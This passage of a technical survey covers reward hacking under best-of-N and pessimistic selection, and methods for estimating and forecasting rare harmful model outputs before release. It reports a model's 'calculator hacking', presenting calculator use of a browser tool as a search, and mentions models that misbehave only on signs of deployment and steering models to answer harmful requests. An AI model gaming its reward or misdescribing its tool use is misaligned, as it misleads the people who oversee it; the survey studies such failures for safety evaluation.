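|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.99% | nearly 100% | 99.97% | 50% |
| B | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01% | 0 | 0.03% | 50% |
| D | 0.0000001% | 0.0000023% | 0.0000023% | 0.006% |
| Expected true reward | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

Protecting against D thus removes the best answer, and at β = 0.1 even a correct score only triples C's probability. The last column suggests that a much smaller coefficient could make C common while keeping D rare, because C starts out 100,000 times as likely as D. The earlier calculation showed that the KL penalty can't separate the two this way. Even with the chi-squared penalty, the reward model must still rank C above A.

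The penalty is weaker against a flaw that ordinary responses already contain. In the earlier padding example, the chi-squared optimum at β = 0.1 raises the share of padded sentences from 12.6% to 28%, compared with 57% for the KL optimum at the same coefficient. But the cut-off here removes the best answers, those with fewer than two padded sentences, which make up 64% of the reference policy's output.

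### Why drawing more samples can hurt

Best-of-N sampling has no explicit penalty. It limits departure from the reference policy only through N, the number of responses drawn. In the padding example, the selected answer becomes more heavily padded as N increases.

| Responses drawn | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| 512 | 1.94 | 0.39 |
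| 8,192 | 2.19 | 0.30 |

Here the true reward falls from the start because padding always makes answers worse. With a more useful reward model, it usually rises first and then falls. Huang and colleagues explain this with two sources of loss. If N is too small, the sample may contain no good response. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If N is too large, the sample contains rare responses that the reward model overrates, and this loss can grow in proportion to

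√(N × mean squared error)

The mean squared error averages the reward model's squared errors over the reference policy's responses. In the running example it is 0.000016, and nearly all of that comes from C. D's error of 3.0 contributes less than a thousandth of the total because D is so rare.

### What coverage buys

How well any selection method can do depends on the reference policy's coverage of the policy it hopes to match. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging the probability ratio, target over reference, across the target policy's responses. A low number means good coverage. For "always answer A" it is 1.01, and for "always answer C" it is 10,000. They prove that the best possible guarantee on the shortfall in true reward is, apart from constant factors,

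√(coverage number × mean squared error)

For A this is 0.004, so a good method is almost certain to do about as well as A. For C it is 0.4, but always answering A falls only 0.2 short of C, so the guarantee doesn't ensure any improvement over A. More computation doesn't change this, because the limit comes from what the reward model has learned about C.

Best-of-N doesn't always reach the best guarantee. Even with an ideal N, its worst-case shortfall grows with the cube root of the mean squared error instead of the square root. With the example's error and a coverage number near 1, the shortfall is about 0.025 instead of 0.004, ignoring constants. Best-of-N nearly reaches the best guarantee if the largest probability ratio is small, and not just the average one.

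### The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm

Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism samples from the chi-squared optimum without training a new policy. It draws N responses, scores them and computes the cut-off λ from the sample. It then accepts each response in turn with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and returns the first one accepted.

With a suitable β, the method achieves the best possible guarantee, apart from constant factors, however large N becomes. β now sets the level of caution, and N affects only the amount of computation. The linear weights also keep the required number of samples manageable. With scores up to 3 and β = 0.1, that number scales with 3/0.1, or 30, apart from a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL optimum by the same technique could take on the order of exp(30), or 10 trillion, samples.

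In practice the advantage over best-of-N depends on the reward model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 responses per question.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
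| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
| ArMo-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it while holding N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that the gap is small because each answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N does nearly as well in that case.

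### Best-of-N under a different error measure

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026), Sriraman and Block argued that the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, measured the wrong things. Developers rarely observe a true numerical reward, and they often judge policies by win rate, the chance that a response beats one from a reference policy. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a reward model's error by how often it misranks two responses from the reference policy.

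By this measure, the example's reward model has an error of about 0.0002, again almost entirely from ranking C below A. The error is the same whether D's score is 3 or 300. Win rate also changes what the answers are worth. Always answering A has a win rate of 50.5%, because most comparisons are ties, while always answering C would win almost every time.

They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible guarantee on win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, and that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse by this standard. The two results are compatible, and the choice between the methods depends on whether the size of a failure matters. Win rate suits a chat assistant that people compare with its rivals, but it is a poor measure if D could injure someone, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss.

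Best-of-N still leads to reward hacking at large N under the new measure. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of the sampled responses by score instead. No response can then become more than about M times as likely as it was before selection, however many responses the system draws. In the padding example with M = 8, the true reward settles at 0.54, whereas with best-of-N it falls to 0.30 at 8,192 draws.

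The rule could also find C if the reward model scored it at 1.0. With M = 10,000 and a sample far larger than M, it would choose C almost every time and D about once in 100,000. With C's actual score of 0.6, it would choose A. M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain more popular wherever a drop in quality at large N isn't a concern.

### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

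A fixed level of caution may be too high for some prompts and too low for others. Yu and colleagues criticise the chi-squared method for penalising all unusual responses alike, including those that are better. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, instead vary the strength of the rule with the scores that each prompt produces. Their method weights each sampled response by

[1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

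Scores run from 0 to 1, and here λ sets how strongly to favour high ones. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential, as under the KL penalty. At α = 2 it is linear. The method estimates how densely the scores cluster near the maximum and raises α when the density is high. Hsu, Lei and Chen argue that the method should be optimistic when high scores are rare, because a cautious rule would miss them, whereas many high scores create more opportunity for reward hacking.

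Suppose a sample contains 999 As and one D, with scores rescaled to 0.27 and 1, and λ = 0.1. Exponential weighting would choose D about 60% of the time, and linear weighting 0.3%. Because D has the highest possible score, the estimate is at its maximum and the method uses the linear rule. Unlike the chi-squared optimum, this rule has no cut-off, so the method would still choose a sampled C almost as often as any single A.

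Hsu, Lei and Chen tested the method on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, drawing up to 1,024 responses per prompt. They report that it reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared method and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. However, the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 responses, and the formula that converts it into α is a heuristic. They also warn that scores with several separate clusters can distort the estimate.

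### Conservative training before online training

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report that a more conservative first stage of training made later reward hacking worse. They first trained Qwen3-14B on recorded comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization, which needs no separate reward model. They tried values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38 for β, the coefficient that holds the policy near its reference. They then trained each version online on school mathematics, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and checked its answers against the correct ones.

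They measure damage as the total amount by which the reward-model score outgrew accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The damage was 31 for the lowest β, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the highest. They propose that conservative training narrows the policy, that a narrow policy produces responses the reward models score unreliably, and that online training exploits the errors.

Their measurements don't support most of this explanation. Entropy after the first stage was 0.81 to 0.82 in all three versions. The most conservative version gained entropy during online training, and its responses were closer to the reward models' training data. Only the last step has some support, since disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09 as β increased.

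The theoretical argument has a problem too. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite, and neither is true in general. With the running example's flawed scores, the entropy of the KL optimum falls from 0.52 at β = 0.1 to 0.005 at β = 0.2, then rises towards the reference policy's 0.057 as β increases further.

The experiment doesn't isolate the first stage either, because the penalty during online training also increased with β. The measure of damage is also fragile. The formula for the gap between score and accuracy divides by the starting value plus a tiny constant. In the least conservative run, the gap fell to about −3 million, which would happen if the first check found no correct answers and a later one found about a third correct. The gap was negative most of the time, and the total ignores negative gaps.

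Results for three settings would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs. They also fit a curve with three adjustable constants to the three points and use it to recommend keeping β below about 1.08. As they acknowledge, such a curve fits three points exactly whatever its form, so the recommendation has little support.

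The general concern is still reasonable, because keeping a policy close to its reference does not correct the reward model that will train it next. To test whether conservative training makes this worse, researchers would need to hold the online penalty fixed, vary only the first stage and repeat each run with several random seeds.

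## Forcing rare actions and estimating how often they occur

Pessimistic methods lower an action's estimated value when there is little evidence about it, but more evidence is often easy to collect. An evaluator can force the action, let the policy continue from there, and record the outcome.

The average outcome of such trials estimates the action's Q value. It needs no importance weights, because the evaluator sets the action and the policy chooses everything afterwards. In the running example, the policy would need about a million ordinary samples to produce 100 Cs and about 100 billion to produce 100 Ds, whereas forcing either answer takes only 100 trials. If each outcome is a pass or a fail, 100 trials give a standard error of at most 0.05, about a quarter of C's advantage of 0.206.

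The evaluator forces a token by adding it to the text so far and letting the model write the rest. If the action is a whole response, nothing follows it, so the evaluator only has to grade the text. Each trial of a token requires generating a full response, which limits the method to a short list of candidates. Trying each of 100,000 tokens 100 times at a single position would take 10 million responses. A critic could supply the shortlist, and the trials would then expose its extrapolation errors.

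### What can go wrong in a forced trial

The judge has to score the forced actions correctly. With the example's reward model, 100 forced Ds would average 3.0, and the repetition would only make that wrong value look precise.

The policy may also perform badly after a forced action, because it rarely encountered the resulting situations in training. Suppose a forced first step opens an unusual proof, which the policy completes 10% of the time. The trials correctly give the step a value of 0.1 under the current policy. With practice the policy might complete the proof 90% of the time, so a step with a low score may still be worth learning.

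Finally, the situation has to be repeatable. A doctor can't give the same patient two treatments from the same starting point. A text prompt is easy to reload, but an agent's files and websites may have changed since the original run.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the last two problems matter. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the final response, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. The earlier responses came from an older model, so the new model had to continue from text it might not have written. The researchers used the share of bad responses to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release.

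For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Because the model was the same, differences from the real rates had to come mainly from the test environment. Environment problems were the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

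This is encouraging for forced trials, but GPT-5.4 probably writes much like its predecessor, and forcing a one-in-a-billion action could take the policy much further from familiar text.

Better simulation can reduce the environment problem. In a test on coding agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the agents' tools. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only network access. A second model, shown a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

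### From severity to frequency

The expected harm from an action is its severity times its frequency. Forced trials can show how bad D is, but not how often the policy will give it. At a billion responses a day, a one-in-a-billion event happens about once a day on average, and any given day has a 63% chance of at least one. An evaluator using ordinary sampling would need about three billion responses with no occurrences to confirm that an event is no more common than that.

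If the event is one exact text on one prompt, the evaluator can compute its probability without sampling by multiplying the model's token probabilities. Most events of interest are broader. For example, "a response that helps someone make a weapon" covers an enormous number of texts, and its probability also depends on what users ask.

### Low probability estimation

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has some precisely specified property when the inputs come from a known distribution. Wu and Hilton studied a model that always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the inputs. They estimated the probability that a random input makes the model output a chosen target token.

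Two of their four methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that favours the target, then reweight the results. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) chooses each input token separately, with probability proportional to

original probability × exp(s/T)

Here s is a gradient-based estimate of how much the token raises the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the method favours tokens with high s. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and scoring the whole input by the target's logit. Because it scores the whole input, it can find tokens that matter only in combination, such as two that must match.

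The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers the model computes internally, and don't need to find an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a normal curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the chance of a gap of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final activations on n inputs into two uncorrelated parts. It pairs every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would make the target the top token. The pairing treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

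Wu and Hilton tested the methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers with eight input distributions, including random English words and fragments of Python code. They chose 256 target tokens for each combination of model and distribution, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion (2³²) runs.

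Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than guessing one constant for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a hard-to-guess sign of real deployment could pose a similar problem.

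### Multilevel splitting and the cost of underestimating

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a billion, for instance, is the product of nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a July 2026 study, apply this idea to activations:

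1. Draw a set of activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, and score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
2. Set a threshold that only some of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Replace the discarded activations with copies of the survivors, and move the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, where the target becomes the top token. The product of the surviving shares is the estimate.

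The method is only as good as the fitted distribution. Some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text.

Parulekar and Liu also changed how to score the estimates. The loss in the earlier study was infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance-sampling methods often gave for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities. An evaluator facing an unknown risk has no such probabilities to use. The new loss for an estimate p of a true probability q is

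q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

with the integral running from q to p. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 they cost the same. At α = 2, leaving out ε, the formula gives the loss that Wu and Hilton used.

| Error in the estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
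| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |

When the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than splitting. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and this loss penalizes overestimates lightly.

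The better estimator therefore depends on the decision. If a company will release a model only if some catastrophic failure is rarer than one in a billion, an estimate 100 times too low could let a dangerous model through, and QLD's bias provides a margin of safety. Splitting is more suitable for an auditor deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first, because QLD's bias directs effort to the wrong ones.

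The comparison is least certain for the rarest tokens. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the reference value comes from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs, so its standard error is about 48% of its value. Parulekar and Liu also used the same small models as the earlier study, and nobody knows whether the ranking holds for models of current size.

### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Most deployed chatbots sample their responses, so a prompt the model nearly always handles safely can still produce a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

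To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they add a vector to the model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample from this altered model and use importance weights to recover the original model's rate. In the running example, an altered policy that gave D half the time would need only about 100 samples to estimate D's frequency to within about 10%, while ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion. The reduction was smaller in their tests, where the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

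The researchers also found that estimates can differ greatly between similar prompts. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 with the rewording that increased it most. The lower figure is far too small for their 10,000-sample checks to confirm, but changes of several orders of magnitude were common.

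An altered model can produce an event more often and still give a poor estimate of how often the original model produces it. If the altered model produces the event in only one of the ways it can happen, most estimates will be too low, with an occasional huge one when the event happens another way. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training the altered model to produce the event more often while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They strengthen the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. Their method needs no examples of the event, unlike that of Angell and colleagues, but it needs a smooth training signal that points towards the event.

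They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, about 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not one in 100 million from one in a billion.

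Other methods leave the model unchanged. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues take a random walk through complete responses, guided by a score. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, this approach found no occurrences of events rarer than about one in 100,000, probably because small edits to a response seldom lead to an isolated rare one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample from the original model but repeatedly shift effort to unfinished responses that seem more likely to lead to the event, judging by the model's internal activations. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on both small models and modern large ones.

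All these methods need access to the model's internals or token probabilities, unless a score of the finished text is enough. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only the responses. They applied multilevel splitting to prompts, raising the threshold for how long or repetitive the response had to be. They could estimate the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 model calls, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were strings of tokens generated by a mathematical formula, so the results allow comparisons between models but don't show how often real users would see such responses.

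### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to a much larger deployment. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A few prompts usually carry much of the risk, so the main forecast is the highest elicitation probability, p, among n prompts. They convert it to a score:

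score = −log(−log p)

The method assumes that, for large n, the highest score rises linearly with log n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts this pattern for many distributions but not all. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

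| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the behaviour, but the worst prompt in a million is forecast to produce it fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. They used as few as 100 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

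The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Relying on only ten scores makes a forecast sensitive to which prompts are in the test set, and a small set may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. For forecasts to 10,000 prompts, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

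Most of these tests also used the probability of one specific sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, as a stand-in for harm. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled responses and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the larger set.

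The test prompts and the larger sets came from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour. If D is likely only on prompts in one rare language, and the test set has none of those prompts, the ten highest scores contain no information about them. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model cause the same problem.

Later work has done more to extend the approach than to test it. Angell and colleagues used their estimates of harmful responses in place of the specific sentence and predicted the worst-case risk well on unseen prompts. But the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method outside language models and trains agents so that their highest risk scores are easier to forecast.

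### Checks against real use

The deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues are a stronger test on large models because the researchers compared their forecasts with actual use. They counted bad responses directly instead of extrapolating. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across releases. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

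Direct counting also can't reliably measure very rare behaviours. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion responses a day, a failure just below that rate would happen nearly 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and using weights to correct for the oversampling, but this would still miss failures that arise only from new uses of the model.
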